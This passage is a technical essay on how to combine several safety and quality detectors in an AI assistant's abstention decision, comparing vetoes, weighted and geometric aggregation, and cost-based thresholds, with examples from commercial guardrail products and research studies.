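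Suppose each detector's scores for sound and faulty drafts follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a threshold that flags 5% of sound drafts catches 80% of faults. If the threshold is moved so that each detector flags only 1.3% of sound drafts, it catches 60% of faults. For the whole assistant, false abstentions fall from 167 to 45, but misses rise from 17 to 39. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of detectors.

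| Detectors | Total false abstentions at 5% each | Rate per detector for a 5% total | Share of its own fault each detector then catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 0.6% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.3% | 38% |

Real detectors can lose much more than this. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports tests of a detector for attempts to get round a model's safeguards, using 4,000 conversations, half of them harmless. The detector prompts a language model for a verdict and a confidence. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught essentially all the attacks with gpt-4.1, now an old model, but none with gpt-4.1-mini, the default.

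The published precision figures imply that the default version catches at least 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, so the detector loses nearly all of its value as the allowed rate drops from 3% to 1%. This is probably because the small model gives the same top confidence to most of the conversations it flags, so no threshold can separate the true alarms from the false ones. A designer who needed a false-alarm rate of 1.3% from this detector would have to change the model, which would increase the median check time from 1.5 to 3.0 seconds.

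### Adding a detector never removes an abstention

Under a veto, as with a single detector, raising a threshold never removes an abstention, and neither does adding a detector.

Let $A_i$ be the set of requests that detector $i$ flags. The veto abstains on the union $A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n$.

- Adding a detector adds another set to the union, and a union keeps all its members when it gains a set.
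- Raising the threshold $t_i$ can only enlarge $A_i$, because any score below the old threshold is also below the new one.

After either change, the rule still abstains on every request it abstained on before. This holds regardless of the detectors' accuracy or independence, as long as the drafts and the existing scores stay the same. That condition would fail if, for example, the system rewrote each flagged draft and scored it again.

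Each new detector adds both correct and false abstentions, and the false ones can outnumber the correct ones. With only its safety, confidence and knowledge-boundary detectors, the health assistant would make 128 false abstentions and catch 65 faults. Adding the context detector would cause 39 more false abstentions and catch 18 more faults.

Under an any-detector veto, adding a new detector can't correct an existing one's wrong flags. If the safety detector wrongly flags refusals, for example, a detector that recognises refusals can't cancel those flags, however high its pass score. The designer would have to improve the safety detector, lower its pass threshold or give up the pure veto.

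### The argument for a veto

The case for letting any detector block an answer rests on three premises:

1. Each condition is necessary. An answer must be safe, correct, within the model's knowledge and suited to the setting.
2. No condition can stand in for another. An excellent result on one doesn't excuse a failure on another.
3. Each detector is reliable enough to decide alone, so its flag is sufficient reason to withhold the answer.

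If all three premises are true, the system should abstain whenever any detector flags a problem. The first two are about what makes an answer good, and the third is about the detectors that measure it.

An example from AWS supports the claim that each condition is necessary for an answer to be useful. The source text says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but contradicts the source. "The capital of UK is London" agrees with the source but doesn't answer the question.

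The properties that detectors actually measure are harder to defend as necessary conditions for a good answer. An answer has to be correct, but the model doesn't have to be confident in it. AWS's older grounding check lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including the reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing that good answers often contain. The newer version allows both, so it measures something closer to a real requirement. Tone is also a matter of degree. A joke to a patient with a lump is unacceptable, but few people would prefer silence to a correct answer that is a little brusque.

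The claim that meeting one condition can't make up for failing another is convincing when the conditions concern different harms, as with the accurate answer about forging a prescription. It is much less convincing when two detectors give evidence about the same thing. Suppose the knowledge-boundary detector flags a question about last week's drug recall because of the date, but the system has retrieved the regulator's notice and a grounding check finds that the draft follows it closely. The high grounding score is a good reason to disregard the flag, but the veto still makes the system abstain because it doesn't let one score offset another.

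The premise about reliability is the hardest to satisfy. In the health-assistant example, each detector flags about 69 of the 1,000 questions, of which 45 are sound, 20 have the fault it looks for and 4 have some other fault. About 35% of its flags therefore fall on faulty questions. Of the assistant's 250 abstentions, 226 come from a single flag, and more than two-thirds of these are mistakes. The detectors aren't bad by the standards of the guards described earlier, but faults are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate on 900 sound questions produces more flags than a high detection rate on the 25 questions that have the fault a detector looks for.

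A detector that still caught 80% of the cases with its target fault would need a false-alarm rate below 2.4% for its flags to be right more often than wrong. Designers might accept less reliable flags, because a flag that is right one time in three can justify abstaining if a miss does far more harm than a false abstention. Whether a detector is reliable enough therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the veto doesn't take into account.

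One poor detector can also make the whole system abstain too often, because the veto's false-abstention rate is at least as high as its worst detector's. If the safety detector flagged 20% of sound questions and the others stayed at 5%, false abstentions would rise from 167 to 283.

A veto can work well when the detectors are accurate and catch different failures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that stops a robot if either of two detectors warns of failure. A consistency detector measures how much the robot's planned movements change from one moment to the next, and a vision-language model uses video of the robot to assess whether it is making progress. On tasks where the robot mostly failed by moving steadily but achieving nothing, the consistency detector alone caught 44% of the failures. Both detectors together caught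 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate.

The veto helped less where one detector was already enough. When the robots had to close a box and failed by moving erratically, the consistency detector caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successful runs. Adding the video detector raised these figures to 100% and 13%, and lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%. The video detector's own false-alarm rate was 9%, so the formula for independent detectors gives $1 - 0.94 \times 0.91$, or 14.5%, close to the measured 13%.

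Agia and colleagues set the consistency detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs, to limit that detector's false alarms to about 5% of similar successful runs. The limit doesn't cover the two detectors combined, and Agia and colleagues warn that stopping when either one raises an alarm could increase false alarms.

### How products that use a veto set their thresholds

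Several large companies sell or publish safeguards that block content for any single violation. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a service that checks each input against all configured policies in parallel. If the service blocks the input, the user receives a preset message and the system discards the model's output. Otherwise, the service checks the response the same way, though it can mask sensitive personal information instead of blocking the whole response.

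According to Microsoft's *default safety policies*, Azure OpenAI blocks a request when its content exceeds the severity threshold for a risk category, and returns an error that names the category. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a violation triggers a "tripwire", which blocks by default. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains how to turn this off and read each detector's result, so a developer could replace the veto with another rule.

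| Product | What the developer sets | Suggested or default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | a strength for each category of harm; a minimum score for grounding and for relevance | 0.7 for grounding and relevance in conversational uses |
| Google Model Armor | a confidence level for each filter | High for hate speech and harassment, Medium for attacks on the model's safeguards |
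| Azure OpenAI | a severity level for each category of harm | Medium for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm |
| OpenAI Guardrails (jailbreak detector) | a minimum confidence that the text is an attack | 0.7 |

A High setting can mean opposite things in different products. In Model Armor, a High threshold is the most permissive because the filter flags only text classified as a violation with very high confidence. In Amazon Bedrock, High strength is the strictest and blocks even content classified as harmful with low confidence (AWS, *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*).

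Raising the two thresholds of 0.7 also has opposite effects. A high AWS grounding score means the response is better grounded, so raising the threshold blocks more. AWS accepts thresholds only up to 0.99, because a threshold of 1 would block everything. A high OpenAI jailbreak confidence means a jailbreak is more likely, so raising the threshold blocks less. OpenAI suggests 0.8 to 0.9 for developers with too many false alarms and about 0.6 for those who want to catch subtler attacks.

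The advice on where to start reflects a worry about false abstentions. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warns that the strictest level, "Low and above", carries a high risk of blocking harmless content and recommends against it for general categories such as harassment. That level might suit detecting attacks on the model's safeguards, where a miss is more serious. Google Cloud also recommends separate settings for prompts and responses, because they carry different risks. AWS favors stricter settings for accuracy in some cases, suggesting that a customer-facing finance application may need a high grounding threshold.

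All of this advice concerns one filter at a time, but users experience the combined effect of all the filters. Developers can measure that effect directly by sending a set of harmless requests with every filter set to log violations without blocking anything. Model Armor calls this mode "inspect only", and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar "detect" mode. The veto's false-abstention rate is the share of these requests that at least one filter flags. This measurement doesn't rely on the detectors being independent.

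A veto also lets a system that runs its detectors in parallel stop early, because one flag settles the decision and the remaining detectors can be cancelled. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard* documents software that does this for requests to language models. The system still can't send an answer until every detector has cleared it, so answering takes at least as long as the slowest detector. When the system does stop early, it has no results from the cancelled detectors, and it may need them to give the user the right reason for abstaining.

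### What the veto cannot see

Suppose all four thresholds are 0.70 and a draft scores 0.72 on every detector. No detector flags it, so the veto passes the draft. If the scores are calibrated and the four faults are independent, the chance that the draft has none of them is $0.72^4$, or 27%, so the draft that passed is probably faulty.

Suppose another draft scores 0.99 on three detectors and 0.69 on the fourth. The chance that it has no fault is $0.99^3 \times 0.69$, or 67%. The veto withholds this draft, although it is more than twice as likely as the previous one to have no fault.

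Raising the thresholds doesn't solve the problem. Guaranteeing at least a 70% chance of a faultless answer would require setting each threshold to about 0.915, since $0.915^4$ is 0.70. The veto would then withhold a draft with scores of 0.90, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, even though the draft has an 87% chance of being faultless. Any set of separate thresholds has this weakness, because each detector's minimum stays the same however high the other scores are.

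The veto goes wrong here because it turns the scores into yes-or-no votes before combining them. Scores of 0.02 and 0.69 both become flags, and scores of 0.72 and 0.99 both become clearances. Kallas cites several studies of sensor networks in which rules that combined the sensors' full readings performed better than rules that combined their yes-or-no votes. Each sensor had to transmit more data, which is a real drawback for sensors spread over a wide area but a trivial one for four detectors that each produce a single number.

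## Weighted aggregation and when it keeps a veto

Weighted aggregation uses the scores themselves instead of first turning each one into a flag. With weights $w_i$ and a single threshold $t$, the rule is:

$$\text{abstain if } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i < t; \qquad \text{answer if } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i \ge t.$$

The weights are positive. If they add up to 1, the total stays between 0 and 1, and equal weights give the plain average of the scores.

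### Compensation

A weighted sum allows compensation, which means a good score on one detector can make up for a bad score on another. The weights determine how much a gain on one detector offsets a loss on another. If confidence has twice the weight of context, a rise of 0.10 in the confidence score cancels a fall of 0.20 in the context score.

Suppose the health assistant drafts an accurate, well-worded answer to the request about forging a prescription. The draft gets a pass score of 0.10 for safety and 0.95 from each of the other three detectors. With equal weights, the total is

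$$\frac{0.10 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95}{4} = 0.7375,$$

or about 0.74. A threshold of 0.70 passes this draft. The veto stops it, because 0.10 is far below the safety threshold of 0.8. Even a safety score of 0 would leave the average at 0.71, so with these settings the safety detector could never stop a draft that the other three rate at 0.95.

Giving safety more weight makes it easier for a low safety score to block a draft, but harder for a low score from any other detector to do so. If safety has weight $w$ and the other three share the rest equally, the total for this draft is $0.95 - 0.85w$, which falls below 0.70 once $w$ exceeds 0.294. With a safety weight of 0.31, each of the others has 0.23. A draft that scores 0.10 for the knowledge boundary and 0.95 for everything else totals 0.75 and passes.

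*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, with any choice of positive weights, a weighted score for ranking whole systems can place a system that scores 0 on the critical measure above one that gets the same middling score on every measure. If the first system scores 1 on all the other measures, its total is 1 minus the critical weight. With a critical weight of 0.25, it totals 0.75 and outranks a system that scores 0.70 throughout. The paper allows a weighted score to rank systems that already meet the critical requirement, but not to decide whether they meet it.

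Decision researchers have long distinguished additive rules, which let a strength in one attribute compensate for a weakness in another, from conjunctive rules, which test each attribute on its own. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that compensation means something different when the attributes are safety conditions. Someone who accepts a longer commute for a cheaper flat is expressing a preference, but a system that accepts a more dangerous answer because it is better written is allowing success on one condition to offset failure on another.

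Designers don't always distinguish weighted aggregation from a veto. Zabolotnii found a software vendor whose introductory example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% chance of being a request for the user's credentials scores only 0.38 if the other two risks are absent, so it isn't quarantined. The vendor's guide to guardrails instead compares each hazard with its own threshold.

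### The exact condition for yes-or-no signals

If each detector reports only a flag or no flag, we can say exactly when a weighted sum and a veto agree. The condition is simplest on a risk scale. Let $m_i$ be 1 if detector $i$ flags the draft and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted rule abstains when the risk sum reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{abstain if } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i m_i \ge \tau, \qquad w_i > 0,\ \tau > 0.$$

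This rule makes the same decision as the veto on every combination of flags if and only if $\tau$ is no greater than the smallest weight. Zabolotnii's proof covers the three possibilities:

- If no detector flags the draft, the sum is 0, which is below $\tau$. Both rules answer.
- If at least one detector flags it and $\tau$ is no greater than the smallest weight, that one flag already brings the sum to $\tau$ or more. Both rules abstain.
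- If $\tau$ is greater than some weight $w_j$, consider a draft that only detector $j$ flags. Its sum is $w_j$, which is below $\tau$, so the weighted rule answers and the veto abstains.

On a fixed set of test cases, the "only if" part also assumes that the set includes, for each detector, a case that only that detector flags. Otherwise, the two rules could agree on the whole set by chance.

Suppose three detectors have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the threshold is 0.25 or lower, any one of them can stop a draft alone. At a threshold of 0.28, the third can't, but each of the first two still can. Above 0.45, no detector can stop a draft alone.

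With equal weights, the risk sum depends only on the number of flags. If the health assistant's four detectors each have a weight of 0.25, a threshold of 0.25 gives the veto, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the rule that requires two flags, which caught 12 of the 100 faults.

Unequal weights can give some detectors a veto while letting others trigger abstention only in combination. Suppose the safety detector has a weight of 0.4, the other three have 0.2 each, and the assistant abstains when the weights of the detectors that flag a draft total at least 0.4. It then abstains on a safety flag or on any two other flags. If the detectors err independently, it makes 51 false abstentions, compared with 167 when every detector has a veto, and catches 20 of the 25 harmful requests but only 9 of the 75 drafts with other faults.

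### The same condition on a pass scale

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) gives a matching result for gates that check an AI agent's action before the agent carries it out. Each gate scores the action from 0 to 1, and a score of 0 is a veto. The weighted rule admits the action if the weighted sum of the scores reaches a threshold $t$.

Let $W$ be the sum of all the weights. If gate $j$ scores 0, the total is at most $W - w_j$, the leave-one-out sum for gate $j$, which it reaches when every other gate scores 1. The largest leave-one-out sum omits the smallest weight, so it equals $W - w_{\min}$. A vetoed action can get through if and only if $t \le W - w_{\min}$.

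This is the same condition for yes-or-no signals, apart from ties. Each flag removes its weight from the pass total, so the pass total equals $W$ minus the risk sum. A pass threshold $t$ therefore corresponds to a risk threshold $\tau = W - t$, and apart from ties, $t$ is high enough to preserve every veto exactly when $\tau$ is at most $w_{\min}$. When the total equals the threshold, Zabolotnii's rule refuses and Besanson's admits.

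The table shows both versions for four detectors with weights of 0.25.

| | Risk sum | Pass sum |
|---|---|---|
| The rule answers when the total is | below the threshold | at or above the threshold |
| Total with no flags | 0 | 1 |
| Total with one flag | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Thresholds that match the veto | above 0, up to and including 0.25 | above 0.75, up to and including 1 |

The last column caps the threshold at 1 because a higher threshold would preserve every veto but also withhold drafts that no detector flags.

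When the weights add up to 1, the smallest of $n$ weights can't exceed $1/n$, so every detector can have a veto only if the pass threshold is above $1 - 1/n$. This bound is 0.75 for four detectors and 0.95 for twenty. With a threshold of 0.70, the health assistant's four detectors can't all have a veto, whatever their weights.

A weighted sum can keep a veto. Suppose three scores each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2.5. Three perfect scores total 3 and pass, but an action with one score of 0 can total at most 2, so it fails. An independent review used this example to refute a claim in an earlier draft of Besanson's paper that any total that rises with every score, and that admits at least one action, must let some vetoed action through.

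### Why continuous scores are different

Both conditions assume that a flag removes a detector's whole contribution to the pass total. With continuous scores, a flag removes only part of it. For example, the knowledge-boundary detector flagged the ibuprofen draft with a score of 0.35, which still counts towards the total.

Besanson found this difference while checking the leave-one-out result by computer. In that system, a gate can block an action, which scores 0, or escalate it to a person, which also holds the action back but scores 0.25. When the check counted both responses as vetoes, 25 of 800 randomly chosen settings contradicted the result. The contradictions disappeared when it counted only scores of 0 as vetoes.

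With continuous scores and two or more detectors, no weighted sum matches the veto on every draft. Two drafts show why, using the health assistant's thresholds of 0.8 for safety, 0.7 for confidence, 0.6 for the knowledge boundary and 0.7 for context:

- One draft scores exactly 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The veto passes it, and its average is 0.70.
- Another scores 0.79 for safety and 1 for everything else. The veto withholds it, and its average is about 0.95.

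Any threshold on the average that passes the first draft also passes the second. No choice of positive weights rules this out. If the second draft keeps its advantage on the other detectors, a small enough shortfall from the safety threshold still leaves it with the higher total.

A high enough threshold can still stop every draft that the veto stops. With equal weights, the threshold must be 0.95, because a draft with a safety score just under 0.8 can total almost that much. The assistant would then also withhold a draft that scores 0.94 on all four detectors. A designer could instead turn the scores into flags before adding them, which would make the exact condition apply again, but the sum would lose the same information as the veto.

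### The two rules on the same cases

Besanson counted how often compensation is possible with three gates. Each gate has five responses, scored from 1 for admitting the action to 0 for blocking it, so there are 125 combinations. In 98 of them, at least one gate blocks or escalates, and the system should hold the action. Besanson tested the weighted rule at 264 settings, combining 66 sets of weights with four thresholds. At the worst setting, the rule admitted 48 of the 98 combinations, while a veto by definition admits none.

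One setting that gives the figure of 48 puts all the weight on a single gate, with a threshold of 0.5. It ignores the other two gates, so it admits 75 combinations, but only 27 of them pass all three gates. Nobody would choose these weights if all three gates mattered.

An equally weighted average does almost as badly at the same threshold, though. Counted the same way, it admits 45 of the 98 combinations at a threshold of 0.5, but only 3 at 0.7. Each of those 3 has two perfect scores and one escalation, for an average of 0.75. A combination with a block averages at most 0.67, so it falls below 0.7. These figures count possible combinations, some of which may never occur in practice.

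Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half of the changes are faulty, and half are similar but harmless. Of the 87 faulty changes, the system should block 63 and send 24 to a person for review. Both rules used the same three yes-or-no signals. The weighted rule ran first with the settings from the vendor's example (weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and a threshold of 0.6), and then with the best settings Zabolotnii could find in hindsight.

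| Result | Veto | Example weights | Tuned weights | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a change that it should have blocked | 0 | 56 | 0 | 63 |
| Passed a change that needed human review | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Refused a harmless change | 2 | 0 | 2 | 87 |

The exact condition explains these results. With the example settings, no single weight reaches the threshold of 0.6, so a case needs at least two flags to be refused, and few of the faulty changes had two. The tuned rule's threshold of 0.05 is below its smallest weight, 0.25, so any one flag is enough and the rule acts as a veto. It makes the same decision as the veto on every case, including the two harmless changes that both refuse.

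Zabolotnii tuned the system by trying the three weights in all six orders with 19 thresholds, for a total of 114 settings. Thirty settings matched the veto on every case, namely all six orders at each of the five thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25. This proportion depends on which settings Zabolotnii chose to try, so it isn't an estimate of how many real systems have bad weights.

The zeros in the table call for caution because Zabolotnii had already used the same cases to improve the detectors. In a first run, the veto and the tuned sum each let through 7 of the 24 changes that needed review. Zabolotnii then altered one detector and ran the same cases again. An earlier version of the case set had 280 cases, but most were near-copies of one another, and Zabolotnii rebuilt the set so that each case tests something different.

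A second set of 124 cases gives a better idea of how the detectors perform on unfamiliar faults. A model from another company wrote them from a description of the policy, without seeing the detectors or the earlier cases. The veto passed 35 of the 79 faulty changes and refused 1 of the 45 harmless ones. The tuned sum made the same decision as the veto on every case. The example weights passed 78 of the 79 faulty changes.

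Arguably, 19 of the 35 misses are not failures of the detectors. Zabolotnii judged that 17 lay outside what the detectors were meant to catch and that 2 resulted from the test set-up. That leaves 16 misses among 62 cases, or 26%.

These results show how a threshold can disable a veto, but not which rule works better in a deployed system. All the signals were yes-or-no, all the cases came from one kind of coding task, and Zabolotnii hasn't released the detectors, so nobody else can rerun the comparison. The study also didn't measure the delay and extra work that refusals cause.

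### No rule supplies a missing detector

The veto and the tuned sum passed the same 35 faulty changes because no detector flagged any of them. A rule uses only the detectors' scores, so if a faulty draft and a sound one get the same scores, it must either pass both or withhold both.

Besanson planted two kinds of data error that none of the three gates covered. Across 30 simulated runs, neither the individual gates nor their combination detected any of these errors. The combined system covered exactly the faults that at least one gate covered.

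For the health assistant, catching a fifth kind of fault requires a fifth detector or a broader version of an existing one. For example, changing the weights won't protect another patient's details if no detector checks whether an answer reveals them.

However, a fault can affect a continuous total without raising a flag. The draft that scored 0.72 on every detector raised no flags with thresholds of 0.70, but a rule that requires an average of 0.80 would withhold it.

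### The case for compensation

Adding scores works well when several detectors give weak evidence about the same fault. Suppose each of four detectors catches only 26% of wrong drafts at a threshold that flags 5% of sound ones. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width and their errors are independent, adding the four scores makes the gap between the average scores of sound and wrong drafts four times as large but only doubles the random spread. The sum then catches 64% of wrong drafts while still flagging 5% of sound ones.

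A veto with the same four detectors catches 37% of wrong drafts. Keeping the total false-alarm rate at 5% limits each detector to 1.3%, and few wrong drafts are bad enough to raise a flag at that rate.

The result reverses when each detector looks for a different fault, as in the health assistant. A draft with one fault then has one low score and three scores that add only noise to the total. The table compares the rules in both situations, with each rule withholding 5% of sound drafts.

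| Four detectors | Faults the veto catches | Faults the equal-weight sum catches |
|---|---|---|
| All weak, all looking for the same fault | 37% | 64% |
| All good, each looking for a different fault | 61% | 34% |

Tests on language models support adding scores together when they all measure the same fault. Bouchard and Chauhan found that a tuned weighted average of confidence scores typically detected wrong answers better than any of its components. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) extended the test to longer answers and code, using four models that are now old. It measured the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. On this measure, the best of four ways of combining the scores beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings.

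The gains were often small, such as a rise from 0.87 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming problems. The largest, 0.04 to 0.07, were for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics. Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score using its results on the test questions, which a real designer couldn't do, so the practical advantage over a single score may be larger. They needed as few as 100 graded answers to see an improvement.

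Combining scores helped little when the scores were too similar. A combination of six scores based only on token probabilities beat the best of the six in 11 of 20 settings. A combination of scores that compared repeated answers in different ways beat its best single score in 19 of 20. On one set of mathematics problems, a plain weighted average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86, while a more flexible method reached 0.90 for both Gemini models.

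A second argument for compensation is that one noisy measurement shouldn't always determine the outcome. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to the recommendations in the Kuaishou app and tests them on users. The tests track several business measures, and some will fall by chance even if a change is good. The system therefore combines the measures into a weighted score, so it doesn't automatically reject a change when one measure falls.

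That argument is stronger for business measures than for safety. A company can reasonably accept slightly less of one kind of revenue for more of another, and it can extend a trial if the results are unclear. *AgentX* gives no figures comparing its weighted score with single-measure vetoes. It also keeps a hard block on changes that cause severe falls, and it sends changes that cause moderate falls to a person, who can approve them if the benefit is large enough.

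### Keeping a floor under a weighted total

Hospitals have combined the two rules for years. In the National Early Warning Score, nurses score each of a patient's vital signs from 0 to 3, where higher means further from normal, and add up the scores. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent response, and a total of 7 or more triggers an urgent or emergency response. A score of 3 on any single sign also triggers an urgent response from ward staff, even if the total is low.

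Studies disagree about how much the single-sign trigger adds. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues examined the risk of serious outcomes within 24 hours for patients with total scores of 3, 4 and 5. They concluded that the total separates high-risk from low-risk patients better than an extreme value on one sign does.

Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) also favoured the total in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, a study of 511 frail older patients. Before the study, they had set the alert for their revised score at a total of 4 or a score of 3 on any one sign. After comparing accuracy and workload, they recommended a total of 5 instead. About half of the alerts at that level came before a deterioration.

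By contrast, the emergency-department study *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* found that, among 1,586 patients, a system that reacted to single signs was more strongly associated with death than any threshold on the total score, although all of them predicted poorly. The total score did better for one outcome, admission to intensive care.

A failing heart or a severe infection can disturb several vital signs at once, so vital signs are more like the four weak detectors of one fault than the health assistant's detectors. A total score is therefore more useful for vital signs than for harm and tone.

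A stricter mixture applies the vetoes first and calculates a total only for what passes. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to industrial operators, works this way. Advice that fails any hard check gets no score, so good results on other measures can't make up for the failure. Advice that passes gets a weighted total of five measures, with the largest weight, 0.30, on its verified physical consequences.

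The health assistant could combine a low floor for each detector with a threshold on the average. Suppose the floor is 0.5 for safety and 0.4 for the others, and the average must reach 0.70. The forged-prescription draft falls below the safety floor, so the assistant withholds it despite its average of 0.74. The ibuprofen draft averages 0.71, but its knowledge-boundary score of 0.35 is below the floor, so the assistant withholds it too. A draft with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.69 passes, whereas a veto at 0.70 would stop it.

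Another option is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a weighted geometric mean of four scores for checking mathematical reasoning. With equal weights, this is the fourth root of the product of the scores. In their example, three scores are 0.9 and one is 0, so the ordinary average is about 0.68 but the geometric mean is 0. They also consider using the lowest score alone, which amounts to a veto if all the thresholds are equal, but object that one badly calibrated score could then control every decision.

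Shukla and colleagues have so far published the design but no test results. The arithmetic still shows how the design would behave. The next table applies a threshold of 0.70 to four drafts. Its last column gives the chance that a draft has no fault, assuming calibrated scores and independent faults.

| Pass scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Chance of no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
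| 0.10, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.74, answer | 0.54, abstain | 0.10, abstain | 9% |
| 0.93, 0.74, 0.35, 0.82 | 0.71, answer | 0.67, abstain | 0.35, abstain | 20% |
| 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72, answer | 0.72, answer | 0.72, answer | 27% |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.92, answer | 0.90, answer | 0.69, abstain | 67% |

The geometric mean ranks the drafts by their chance of having no fault, because under these assumptions that chance is the product of the scores. The average puts the first three in the wrong order, and ranking by the lowest score puts the best draft below the one whose scores are all 0.72.

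The geometric mean still lets high scores compensate somewhat for a low one. With three perfect scores and a threshold of 0.70, the fourth score can fall to 0.24 before the assistant abstains. The threshold is also much less strict than it looks, because a draft with a geometric mean of 0.70 has only a 24% chance of being faultless.

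## The rule that minimises expected cost

Most of the thresholds so far have been round numbers such as 0.70. If a designer can assign a cost to each kind of error, those costs determine the threshold.

Let $p$ be a calibrated estimate of the chance that a draft is faulty, $M$ the cost of a miss and $A$ the cost of a false abstention. Passing the draft costs $pM$ on average and abstaining costs $(1-p)A$, so abstaining is cheaper when

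$$p > \frac{A}{A+M}.$$

If a miss costs as much as four false abstentions, the system should abstain whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20%.

The same calculation gives the cost ratio that an existing threshold implies. On a calibrated pass score, a threshold of 0.7 is right if a miss costs 2.3 times as much as a false abstention, and 0.95 is right if it costs 19 times as much. A designer who keeps 0.7 because it is the default has accepted the ratio of 2.3, perhaps without knowing it.

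Researchers call this Chow's rule. They usually assign a cost of 1 to every wrong answer and a flat cost $c$ to every abstention, even when the answer would have been wrong, so the system abstains when the chance of error reaches $c$. The two versions lead to the same decisions if the flat version assigns a cost of $A$ to an abstention and $M + A$ to a wrong answer.

*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general form of the rule, which allows for errors that do different amounts of harm. It abstains when the expected loss from answering is at least $c$. Suppose the loss is 2 for giving the wrong opening hours for a clinic, 50 for giving a wrong dose, and $c = 1$ for abstaining. With a 20% chance of error, the expected loss from answering is 0.4 for the opening hours and 10 for the dose. The system should answer the first question and abstain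 on the second, although the confidence score is the same.

The system always abstains when $c = 0$ and never abstains when $c$ is greater than the largest possible loss. For questions with only two possible answers, researchers usually keep $c$ below 0.5, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time and the system would never abstain with a higher $c$. This limit doesn't apply to open questions, where a draft can have a 90% chance of being wrong, so a $c$ of 0.6 could make sense in a trivia game where a wrong guess does little harm.

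### Two signals

Chow's rule uses the chance of error, which a model's confidence can estimate poorly when the input is unlike anything in its training data. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) studies a classifier that should abstain both on familiar inputs it would probably get wrong and on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a classifier trained to label cats and dogs should abstain on a picture of an aeroplane.

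They prove that confidence alone can't always do both jobs. Suppose an app identifies four kinds of pill from photographs, and one photograph fits all four equally well but might also show a fifth kind that the app wasn't trained on. The app divides all its probability among the four kinds it knows, so its confidence is 25% whether the chance of the fifth kind is 1% or 90%, and no confidence threshold can separate these two cases.

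The best rule therefore needs a second signal, and its form follows from three charges:

- $c_{\text{in}}$ for abstaining on a familiar input
- $c_{\text{out}}$ for answering an unfamiliar input
- $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for giving a wrong answer to a familiar input

Lemma 3.1 of Narasimhan and colleagues shows that the system minimises the total charge if it abstains exactly when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Bigl(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\Bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

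Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is a possible label, and $P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ is the right label if the input is familiar. Its largest value over $y$ is the chance that the best answer is right, so the first bracket is the chance of error.

The density ratio, $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$, compares how often an input like $x$ occurs among unfamiliar inputs with how often it occurs among familiar ones. A ratio of 0 means it never occurs among unfamiliar inputs, and a ratio of 3 means it is three times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones. The ratio does not depend on how many unfamiliar inputs the system receives overall, which the constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ already account for.

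The inequality compares the cost of answering one input with the cost of abstaining on it. If the input is familiar, answering incurs a cost when the answer is wrong, and abstaining costs $c_{\text{in}}$. If the input is unfamiliar, answering costs $c_{\text{out}}$. Weighting each cost by how often the input occurs in the corresponding group, familiar or unfamiliar, and dividing everything by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the lemma. If the input never occurs among familiar ones, the division is impossible and the system always abstains.

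The rule simplifies when one of the charges takes an extreme value. With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, the density ratio drops out, leaving Chow's rule, which abstains when the chance of error exceeds $c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. With $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, the chance of error drops out, and the system abstains when the density ratio exceeds the same threshold.

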